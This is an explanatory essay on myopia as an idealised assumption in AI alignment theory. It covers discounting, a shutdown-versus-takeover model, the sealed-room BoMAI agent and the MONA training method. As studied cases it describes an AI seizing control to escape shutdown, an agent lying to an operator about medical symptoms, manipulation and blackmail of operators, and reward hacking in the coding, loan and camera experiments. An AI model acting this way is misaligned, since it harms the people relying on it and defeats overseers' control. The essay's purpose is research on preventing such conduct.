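# Idealised assumptions and partial results in AI alignment theory: the case of myopia

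## What a partial result is and what myopia means

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Some of it is experimental and some is theoretical. In the theoretical work, researchers construct a simplified mathematical model of an AI system and its surroundings, then prove something about how the system would behave. These models nearly always contain an idealised assumption, which here means a premise that the researchers know or suspect to be false of real systems. One of the most common is myopia, the assumption that a system chooses its actions for their near-term reward and gives no weight to what comes after.

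Theorists work this way partly because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that "future AI" is an informal concept, and that nobody can analyse it formally until someone replaces it with a well-defined algorithm. Their own algorithm needs far more computation than any computer can provide, but they hope the design features that make it safe will carry over to systems that engineers can build.

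Such work usually yields a partial result, which is a theorem or argument of the form "given assumptions A, property P holds", where P is only part of what alignment requires. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, is a clear example. Here A is that training optimises each action for its own immediate reward, and P is that training gives the system no incentive to use one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one. P leaves out a good deal, such as a chatbot flattering its user within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues state plainly that their method does not address this.

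So a partial result can disappoint because A is false or because P is too weak. On A, the essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* usefully notes that "where there's a proof there's also an assumption". It examines a proof that an AI system would let people switch it off, and tests the proof by loosening its assumptions about the number of rounds, the human's rationality and the costs involved. A relaxation is a new version of a result with one assumption weakened. The most informative relaxations quantify how much weaker the conclusion becomes.

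### Rewards, policies and discounting

Most of the results use the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets out the basic terms. The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that formalises the goal. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each available action. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction, such as one play of a game, and the designer totals the rewards separately for each episode. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count towards a decision.

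Some tasks have no natural end, and there a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is to count later rewards for less. The agent then maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, is the weight that the agent gives to reward one step later. If every step pays 1, the whole sum comes to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a small rise near the top of the scale brings much more of the future into the calculation. At γ = 0 every term after the first disappears, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". It loses nothing by this if its actions affect only the immediate reward. In general it does lose, because grabbing reward now can close off larger rewards later. (Sutton and Barto call γ the "discount rate"; in economics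 a discount rate of zero has the opposite meaning, full weight on the future.)

Regret is how much less a learner earned than a stated benchmark would have. If a learner collects 70 points where the best single action would have collected 80, its regret is 10. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. "Agent" has a broader meaning in reinforcement learning, where a program learning chess counts as an agent even though the mathematics includes no principal.

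### A two-action example

Suppose an AI system writes two reports and an automatic checker grades each one. In the first period, the system can either act honestly, which earns 1 now and 1 later, or tamper with the checker, which earns 0 now and 3 later. If the system discounts later reward by a factor γ, honesty is worth 1 + γ and tampering is worth 3γ. It therefore tampers exactly when 3γ > 1 + γ, that is, when γ > 1/2.

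| Discount factor γ | Honest action (1 + γ) | Set-up action (3γ) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | honest |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | indifferent |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | set-up |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | set-up |

The theorem "this agent never chooses the set-up" holds for any γ below one half, including γ = 0, but fails at γ = 0.6. That threshold depends on the payoffs. If the set-up lowers the agent's reward by c now and raises it by g later, compared with honesty, the agent chooses the set-up when γ exceeds c/g. In the example, c is 1 and g is 2. If the later reward from tampering were 101 instead of 3, g would be 100, and a discount factor of 0.02 would be enough for the agent to choose the set-up. Only γ = 0 protects against every possible payoff, so a designer who cannot bound the reward from tampering cannot treat "nearly myopic" as good enough. Myopia is here what the economist Dani Rodrik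 calls a critical assumption, one whose realistic weakening would change the conclusion.

Saklakov (2026) analyses a model with the same structure in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An agent earns r at every step but faces a probability p, at every step, that people will shut it down permanently. It can instead seize control, which permanently removes the risk of shutdown, but it then loses that step's reward and a one-time amount C. Staying cooperative is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and seizing control at once is worth −C + γr/(1 − γ). At γ = 0, these values are r and −C, so cooperation is better. At γ = 0.99 with a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the agent gains by taking over unless C exceeds roughly 49r.

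The same formulas give the crossing point, which is γ = 1/(1 + √p) when C is zero, or about 0.91 for p = 1%. Raising C to ten steps' reward moves it to about 0.975. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured r, p or C for a real system. The model also assumes that the agent's reward contains no penalty for overriding people.

### Three uses of an assumption

The objection that real systems are not like the model has a different force depending on why the theorist made the assumption.

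Some assumptions keep the mathematics tractable. Saklakov assumes that an attempted takeover always succeeds, "to keep the analysis simple", and that the chance of shutdown never changes. The Markov decision process is itself a simplification of this kind, because the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto describe a tension between how widely such a model applies and how much can be proved about it. When a simplification is doubtful, one can redo the calculation without it. For example, if some takeover attempts in Saklakov's model failed and ended in shutdown, taking control would be worth less and the threshold for γ would rise.

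An assumption that makes a proof easier can make the computation harder. Cohen and colleagues assume that the hypotheses their algorithm starts with include the true description of the environment. Their proof that the algorithm comes to perform at least as well as a human depends on this assumption. But to be sure of including the true description, they need a set of hypotheses so large, such as all computable functions, that no machine can run the algorithm.

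Theorists also assume one problem away to study another. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* examines whether short-sightedness would stop an AI system from deceiving its trainers, and for its main test case it assumes that the system maximises exactly the reward that training gives it. Whether training produces systems with that goal is a separate, large question, and leaving it out isolates the effect of the time horizon. Farquhar and colleagues similarly reduce cheating spread over several steps to cheating within one step, and leave the rest to other methods. The finding stands even if an assumption of this sort is false, but someone still has to solve the omitted problem without undoing the first solution.

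Other assumptions are specifications for something that engineers would have to build. The agent of Cohen and colleagues runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and no information can leave while the door is shut. The paper does not assume that existing computer rooms are like this, and it includes a design for one that would be. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also assumes an agent that can refuse changes to its goal without any loss. The agent then myopically maximises the value that it predicts, under its original goal, if it were to refuse, but it does not actually refuse. The relevant doubts about a specification are whether anyone could meet it, what they would have to give up to do so, and how an inspector would check, rather than whether today's systems meet it.

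The same premise can serve more than one of these purposes. In the two-action example, γ = 0 is a convenient starting point for a calculation, while in *MONA* it is an instruction to whoever runs the training.

### Senses of myopia

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* takes the word "myopia" from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and lists "stop-gradients" and "directionality" as other names for the same loose cluster of ideas. A stop-gradient in machine-learning code makes the training process treat one quantity as a constant, so training doesn't push the system to change it. The cluster contains several properties that are easy to confuse.

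In the strictest sense, which concerns only time, a myopic agent has a discount factor of zero (γ = 0), so it chooses each action only for the very next reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this being "time-limited myopic". In a looser sense, a myopic agent is indifferent to anything after the current episode. Cohen and colleagues' Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence is myopic only in this looser sense, because it plans across all the steps of an episode. The same is true of a chess program that gives up its queen to win twenty moves later but gives no weight to the next game.

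Demski writes w(n, i) for the weight the agent gives to the ith reward when making its nth decision. Under strict myopia, w(n, i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. Under episodic myopia, it is 1 when n and i fall in the same episode and 0 otherwise. An ordinary discounting agent has w(n, i) = γ^(i − n) for the present reward and all later ones.

A further sense of myopia, which no table of weights captures, is indifference to how one's answer influences the world. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a bank will fail. If it publishes "yes", depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it publishes "no", they stay calm and the bank survives, so either forecast comes true. A forecaster with γ = 0 earns its full reward whichever it picks, and if panic is more predictable than calm, it has a reason to cause the panic. Strict myopia about time therefore permits steering the world when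 the reward for doing so is immediate. To exclude such steering, the agent would have to score its possible answers as though they had no effect on the world.

Hubinger has proposed that the safest kind of myopic agent would have a goal that concerns only its own output, not the output's effects. Demski worries that anyone can restate a goal about the world as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output according to its expected effects. Hubinger replied that the scoring must not involve the consequences at all, which conveys the intention but does not yet define this kind of goal.

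Myopia in any of these senses differs from independence between episodes, though Demski at first conflated the two. Independence is a property of the environment, and means that nothing done in one episode affects the next. An agent in such an environment has no use for plans that span episodes, and training does not reward it for learning any, so its behaviour will look myopic whether or not it would exploit a link between episodes if one appeared. An agent can also be myopic in an environment where everything is connected. For example, a program that predicts the next item in a long sequence may remember all the earlier items and still try only to get the next one right, never giving a worse prediction now to make a later item easier to predict.

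*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a small test for myopia. Pressing a button gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that maximises reward within the episode presses the button, while one that also counts the next episode does not. If the episodes were independent, both would press it and an observer could not tell them apart. An agent that doesn't press may still be myopic, because it might be pursuing some other goal within the episode, such as leaving buttons alone. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is not enough to show that it is safe. The essay considers such contrived goals unlikely to matter much in practice.

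The word also has an unrelated use. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) applies "alignment myopia" to a fault in how companies train chatbots, which is that the training relies on what users like in the moment and neglects the effects of long use on their skills, relationships and independence. The theorists instead see short-sightedness as a possible safeguard, because a system that gives no weight to later reward has no reason to scheme for it.

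### Myopic training and the myopic agent

Myopic training rewards each action only for its near-term results, whatever goals the trained system ends up with. A myopic agent chooses its actions based only on near-term reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes the two by using "reward" for the number assigned during training and "utility" for the quantity the agent internally tries to maximise.

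What training rewards and what a system learns to do can differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their own method removes the incentive for multi-step cheating but does not guarantee a policy free of it. According to an essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, it is "worryingly likely" that distant incentives could influence reward-seeking systems, even though local incentives shaped them. A theorem about myopic agents therefore applies to a trained system only if training made the system myopic, which has to be established with experimental evidence.

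## Boxed Myopic AI: a proof that an agent stops seeking outside power

Myopic training may not produce a myopic agent, but a theorist can avoid this problem by writing the objective directly into the agent's algorithm. Cohen and colleagues do this with Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which by definition maximises reward within the current episode. Under stated assumptions, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human would, and eventually has no incentive to gain power outside the room that houses it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the journal version, extends the work.

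### Why AIXI would seek power

AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, lacks the second property. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, updates on the evidence and plans for reward over its whole future. One of these hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer, and the evidence will come to favour it because it is true. If AIXI could then find a plan to seize the computer and keep people away from it permanently, it would carry out the plan, because this would bring maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime. Penalties for cheating would not prevent this, because AIXI would control them too once it had the computer.

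The general claim behind this example is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Cohen and colleagues take from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. It holds that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. BoMAI is meant to be an exception. Power is useful to an agent only if it can change something the agent's goal covers, and BoMAI's goal covers only rewards that the operator will have given before any outside plan can take effect. The thesis still applies inside the room, so BoMAI may well seek influence over the operator.

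### The sealed room

At each step, BoMAI displays a short text on a screen in the sealed room, and the human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode by entering a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.

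No information leaves while the door is shut, so BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then every reward in the episode is fixed. The operator's job is to judge answers. An automatic scorer could do this for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to program one to judge whether a research agenda is promising.

Cohen and colleagues also sketch how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio signals, and types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, including the operator. They think a large company could afford this, and that the job would be much safer than a coal miner's. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking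 neutrinos, since a person blocks very slightly more of them than air does, but a typical person stops only one every few years. The design limits what the operator can send out to some chosen number of bits per episode, which is a weaker guarantee than letting nothing out.

### What myopia does and what the box does

Suppose BoMAI normally earns 6 out of a possible 10 points per episode. It could instead spend part of one episode persuading the operator to install a device outside the box that would raise the reward in every later episode to 10, but it would then earn only 4 points in the current episode. BoMAI counts only the current episode's reward, so it does its normal work. An agent that maximised its total reward over ten episodes would choose persuasion, which earns 4 + 90 = 94 points instead of 60. The box doesn't prevent this, because the operator leaves it between episodes and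 can then install the device, so only myopia removes the incentive.

Without the box, a myopic agent can send messages to the outside world during an episode. An episode has many steps, so the agent might hire someone early on to take over the operator's keyboard before the end. Myopia does not discourage this plan, because the reward arrives within the agent's horizon. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge. Without a sealed room, either debater has an incentive to gain power and settle the debate in its own favour.

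The rule that opening the door ends the episode connects the two safeguards. If the operator could leave and return during an episode, outside events could still affect rewards that BoMAI counts. But the rule also gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator in the room. Commenting critically on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the truthful answer is yes, giving it would make the operator leave and reduce the remaining rewards to zero, so BoMAI answers no. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving. Giving only one reward, which ends the episode, would remove this particular incentive.

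### How BoMAI learns

BoMAI learns how its surroundings work using world-models, which are programs that take the history so far and a possible next action and give probabilities for the next observation and reward. Each model starts with a prior weight. After each observation, BoMAI multiplies every model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. At the start of an episode, it picks the model with the highest weight and follows the policy that would earn the most reward in that episode if the model were true.

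In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions. BoMAI calculates how much it expects such an episode to change its beliefs about the world and the mentor's policy. It hands over control with a probability proportional to this expected information gain, capped at 1. Cohen explained in the forum discussion that a person does the exploring because an agent that explored out of curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check that this was not a "weird cheat code" for reward.

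The theorems about reward depend on Assumption 1 (Prior Support), which is that the true environment μ is among BoMAI's world-models and the mentor's true policy is among the policies it considers. The priors must also have finite entropy, meaning that BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If pᵢ is the probability that the mentor controls episode i, Theorem 1 (Limited Exploration) gives

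E[p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …] ≤ η · Ent(w) / (w(π) · w(μ))

where η is a constant that the designer sets, Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, and w(π) and w(μ) are the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. The proof treats uncertainty as a budget. An episode yields, on average, at least the information gain from exploring times the probability of exploring. Since that probability is itself proportional to the gain, the yield is at least pᵢ²/η. The total cannot exceed the uncertainty that BoMAI began with, so the squares have a finite sum and the mentor's share of episodes falls towards zero.

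Theorems 2 and 3 show that BoMAI's predictions become accurate about what would happen under the mentor's policy and what happens under its own. If BoMAI no longer expects to learn anything from the mentor, it must already predict the results of the mentor's actions well. Theorem 4 (Human-Level Intelligence) follows because BoMAI chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, so it predicts at least as much reward for its own policy as for the mentor's. Because both predictions approach the truth, BoMAI's actual reward per episode is at least the mentor's in the limit.

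Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to far exceed human level, because people do not learn nearly everything that their observations could teach them, but they label this as speculation. "Human-level" here means only that BoMAI collects as much reward as the mentor. The reward comes from the operator's scores, which do not directly measure the quality of the work.

### Why beliefs about what follows the episode matter

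The sealed-room argument shows that outside power is useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI acts on whichever world-model currently has the highest weight, and if that model is false, it could make outside power look useful.

The computer's own memory poses a problem. Suppose the operator types a reward of 0.4. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator typed, and in another it is the number stored in the computer, including any later change to it. The two models make the same predictions unless someone alters the memory, so ordinary experience cannot show which is right. If BoMAI adopts the stored-number model, it has a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later overwrites the 0.4 with a 1. Its objective still covers only the current episode, but under this model that episode's reward depends on later events.

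Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that a causal diagram with safe properties does not guarantee that an agent inside it will behave safely. To address the problem, they use a prior that favours the typed-number model. Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical description of a computer, with one working memory of fixed size ℓ and another of unlimited size. The model can use only the fixed memory during an episode. Between episodes it can use the unlimited memory, but it cannot output rewards.

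The typed-number model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. The stored-number model has to compute what the operator will do outside before it can output the episode's rewards, and that computation has to fit in the fixed memory. Other things being equal, the prior multiplies a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, for each extra memory cell. Ten extra cells cut the weight to about a thousandth of its value at β = 0.5, and to one ten-billionth at β = 0.1.

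### The proof of unambitiousness

In the proof, a world-model is benign if the rewards it outputs match some feature of the real world that does not depend on any outside event caused by the current episode's actions. An agent that plans with a benign model sees no benefit in influencing the outside world, which is what "unambitious" means. The proof assumes that, with probability 1, every non-benign model that is accurate enough about the future under BoMAI's own policy uses more memory within an episode than μ does (Assumption 2, Space Requirements).

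From this comes Theorem 5 (Eventual Benignity). As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

1. The model with the highest weight eventually becomes and stays accurate, by an earlier theorem of Hutter's.
2. A small enough β probably stops BoMAI from choosing models that need more memory than μ. If μ starts with more than 100 times the combined weight of all such models, the chance that they keep returning to first place for ever is below 1%.
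3. By Assumption 2, an accurate model that is not benign would need more memory than μ. After the first two steps have taken hold, BoMAI never chooses one.

Assumption 2 also implicitly relies on the box. If outside events could affect an episode's rewards, the true model μ would itself be non-benign. The assumption would then require μ to use more memory than itself, which is impossible.

| Premise | Content | Used for |
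|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 (Prior Support) | The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses | Theorems 1 to 5 |
| Assumption 2 (Space Requirements) | Accurate non-benign models need more memory within an episode than the true one | Theorem 5 |
| Unnumbered | Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm | Theorem 5 |
| Box assumption 1 | Information crosses space only by matter waves, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves | Sealing the room |
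| Box assumption 2 | The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only body and clothes | Sealing the room |
| Box assumption 3 | The operator cannot control their emission of massive particles that pass through glass | Sealing the room |

### Before the limit

Theorem 5 guarantees that a safe period eventually begins, with a probability that depends on β, but gives no way to find out when. A designer also can't calculate how small β must be, because that depends on the unknown program μ. Lowering β makes BoMAI safer in the limit but probably slower to learn. Modelling a room with a person in it takes a lot of memory, so a smaller β also reduces w(μ). This raises the bound on exploration in Theorem 1, which has w(μ) in its denominator.

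Many statistical guarantees allow a finite number of early mistakes, but a single successful attempt to seize power might be irreversible. Cohen and colleagues concede that their arguments about this early period are only informal. They expect BoMAI to learn very soon, perhaps while the mentor is in control, that opening the door ends its reward. They think it would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This order is plausible, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

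One critic of Cohen's forum post argued that a guarantee in the limit is easier to get than the proof suggests. Whenever a false model leads BoMAI to try something the true model would not recommend, the two models make different predictions, and the false one loses weight. This can happen only finitely often, so BoMAI would eventually stop trying such things even without special treatment of memory. Cohen answered that such an agent becomes safe by trying dangerous actions, whereas his proof makes the predictions about untried actions harmless without testing them. The critic agreed that this was a stronger aim but doubted that the proof achieved it, since many other things similar to memory could cause trouble. They were discussing an early draft with a different prior, but the point about limits seems to apply to the published theorem too.

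Cohen also suggested letting the mentor control many episodes at the start. This helps with part of the problem, but BoMAI's predictions about its own plans then take longer to become accurate, because it does not act on those plans during these episodes.

### An algorithm that nobody can run

Assumption 1 makes BoMAI impossible to run on any real computer, and so does its exhaustive search over sequences of actions. With two possible actions per step and 100 steps per episode, it would have to search 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. Cohen answers that engineers would replace this search with an approximate one, and he compares BoMAI to minimax, the impractical game-playing method that came before the chess and Go program AlphaZero.

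The theorems do not automatically hold for an approximation. Assumption 2 compares every dangerous model with μ, so the proof has nothing to compare them with if the true environment is not among the hypotheses. Cohen acknowledged on the forum that each approximation would need its own check. He was most concerned that one might let in "optimization daemons", which are parts of a learned program that pursue their own goals.

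### Whether the memory assumption is true

Cohen and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence for Assumption 2. For each of ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. The state of each environment takes between 2 and 24 numbers to describe, and the widest layer of these networks ranged from 8 to 1,600 units. Larger environments generally went with larger networks.

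This is weak support, and they do not claim to settle the matter. The networks belonged to agents that control an environment, which is a different task from predicting it. Two versions of a walking task both had 24 numbers in their state, yet the network for one was four times as wide as the network for the other. They found no data comparing an environment with a second one that contains it, which would be the relevant comparison.

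Assumption 2 covers more than the stored-number model. A model also counts as non-benign if it corresponds to nothing recognisable in the real world, and Dai raised an example of this in the forum discussion. The best-scoring model might be a program containing an intelligent being that predicts BoMAI's observations accurately to keep its high weight, then later changes the predictions for its own purposes. Cohen paid $120 for this objection, the largest prize he gave for any comment. In a related exchange he conceded the point and put the chance that such programs would dominate under the draft's prior at perhaps one in five. He later replaced that prior, which penalised running time, and swapped two of the draft's four assumptions for Space Requirements. Assumption 2 rules out such a program predicting the room in less memory than μ, but whether one could is an open question.

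### Influence over the person in the room

None of the theorems rules out BoMAI manipulating the operator. It earns reward for convincing answers, so an answer has to be correct only where the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues regard deception as tolerable because it is not an existential danger, so people can notice it and adjust the design. They add that if a proposal turns out to be faulty, better-informed operators can return and ask for the best argument against the next one. Dai replied that this counter-argument also only has to sound convincing, so the operator would need a counter-argument to it too, and the number of episodes would grow exponentially.

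Blackmail is a more serious possibility. BoMAI could threaten a disaster outside the box unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the threat and stays in control of their own behaviour.

Dai worried most that the operator would not notice being manipulated. Given long enough episodes and answers, he put the probability above 0.9 that BoMAI's best way to earn reward would be hypnosis or something similar, such as teaching the operator a world view that makes them generous. The operator might then spread those ideas outside. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely, because BoMAI would not be aiming at any outside effect and surprising results rarely appear without something optimising for them. He proposed having a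 second person watch the operator and end the episode if necessary, with further changes if that failed. Dai objected that each new attempt adds another chance of a catastrophic form of manipulation. Theorem 5 does not address this disagreement about side effects, because it covers only what BoMAI has an incentive to bring about.

Another commenter argued that the agent is safe because the operator is easy to manipulate. An agent that can get full reward by flattery has no need to break out, but a stubborn operator would give it a reason to try. Cohen disagreed, saying that the agent is safe because it has no goals outside the box, which is true if and only if the box is secure. On his account, a leak would be much more dangerous than a gullible operator.

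There is also a competitive disadvantage. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pointed out that people who can get only answers that look good would quickly fall behind rivals whose AI advisers are less restricted. The 2021 paper includes two variants meant to produce better answers. One puts two debaters in the box and makes both lose if the door opens early. In the other, BoMAI is scored on how well the operator predicts real events after reading its text, and it treats the record of those events as something its actions cannot change. This gives it less reason to deceive. It still needs the box, because otherwise it could raise its score by taking power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

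## MONA: next-step training with an overseer's approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a short-sighted way of training ordinary neural networks, so unlike BoMAI it can run on real computers and needs no sealed room. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In its basic form, MONA rewards each action only for that one step, a shorter horizon than BoMAI's. This alone would leave a system with little skill at long tasks, so an overseer also scores each action for how promising it looks.

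In a post introducing the method, Farquhar and colleagues imagine developers who know that AI systems will do bad things but cannot tell when. They ask whether anyone could still prevent the behaviour, and answer, "In particular cases and ways: yes."

### Reward hacking in one step or several

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues classify it by the number of steps it needs. A step ends when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when the chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward that depends on at least two of its steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a coding system might write weak tests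 and then a poor program that passes them. The tests earn little reward by themselves, and the program would fail proper tests.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This works only if they can recognise the hacking, which is harder when it takes several steps. An early step can undermine the checks on a later one, and a long series of actions can lead to situations so unfamiliar that people have little besides the reward itself to judge by. MONA is meant to leave developers with only single-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be an easier problem.

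### The two objectives

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the system towards the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where the sum runs to the end of the episode and E means the expected value. The second term gives an action credit for whatever it makes possible later, whether or not anyone understands how. MONA removes that term by setting γ = 0, then adds a different source of foresight, so the system maximises

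rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward. The approval reward rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, and can take as long as necessary. The only restriction is that rᴬ must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

The change to the training code is small. After the system attempts a batch of tasks, the programmer cuts each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward and runs the usual update.

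Suppose the overseer scores thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the system's program then passes 70% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training favours trivial tests, because their total is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, against 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 for thorough ones. MONA favours thorough tests, because it compares only the first-step scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The overseer doesn't need to know that trivial tests lead to bad programs, as long as the tests themselves look slightly worse to it. But if trivial tests scored 0.95, MONA would favour them too.

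The ideas behind MONA predate its name. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which try to do what an overseer would approve of instead of pursuing an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues describe their approval reward as a way to formalise and test a similar target. MONA also resembles process supervision, in which a grader scores each step. However, developers who use process supervision now typically train the system to maximise the sum of the scores, so training can still reinforce a step because it raises the scores of later ones. David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2025 that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is "kind of MONA already", because it optimises a single response.

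### Causal influence diagrams and Theorem 3.1

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph of the variables in a decision problem. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are the utilities it tries to maximise, and the rest are features of the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could get more utility by controlling that variable directly.

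Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved a test for such incentives that uses only the diagram. If there is a single decision, the diagram permits a control incentive on a variable X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to a utility node. When such a path exists, whether the agent has the incentive depends on the actual probabilities and utilities.

Theorem 3.1 applies this test to both kinds of training. When a MONA agent takes action aᵢ, it has a control incentive on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode.

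For the proof, take ordinary training first. Every reward from step i onwards is a utility node, and the action reaches each one through the states:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Every later state and reward lies on such a path, so the diagram permits an incentive on all of them. Under MONA, the only utility nodes for action aᵢ are rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, which it reaches through the paths aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ. The action still affects later states and rewards, but no arrows lead from them to a utility node, so the test rules out an incentive on them.

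The proof is short because the diagram already includes the main premise, that nothing after step i affects the approval at step i. Whether that is true depends on how the overseer determines the approval. The agent also still has an incentive to influence rᵢᴬ, so it can gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three deliberately simple environments, and gave both methods the same supervision.

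In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The reward was the fraction of the model's tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it much.

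After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

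Filan questioned why MONA had worked here, since a grader that checked only correctness would score trivial and thorough tests equally, and MONA would then not discourage trivial ones. Lindner replied that the grading model probably also slightly favoured comprehensive tests, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. The team had not tried a grader that checked only correctness. Ordinary training used the same grader and still produced the hack, so the shorter horizon did make the difference. But the result depends on an overseer that rates the step that sets up the hack at least slightly below honest work.

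In the loan experiment, the agent first rewrote a synthetic loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten version. The data was designed so that cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

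The ordinary agent scored well above this, although the monitor almost never objected. Changing only the nationality on the applications made the agent's performance fall sharply, which confirmed that it was passing on the forbidden information in its rewritten applications. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change had no effect on its performance.

The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box that goes in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by first blocking the camera's view with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole to collect the reward twice.

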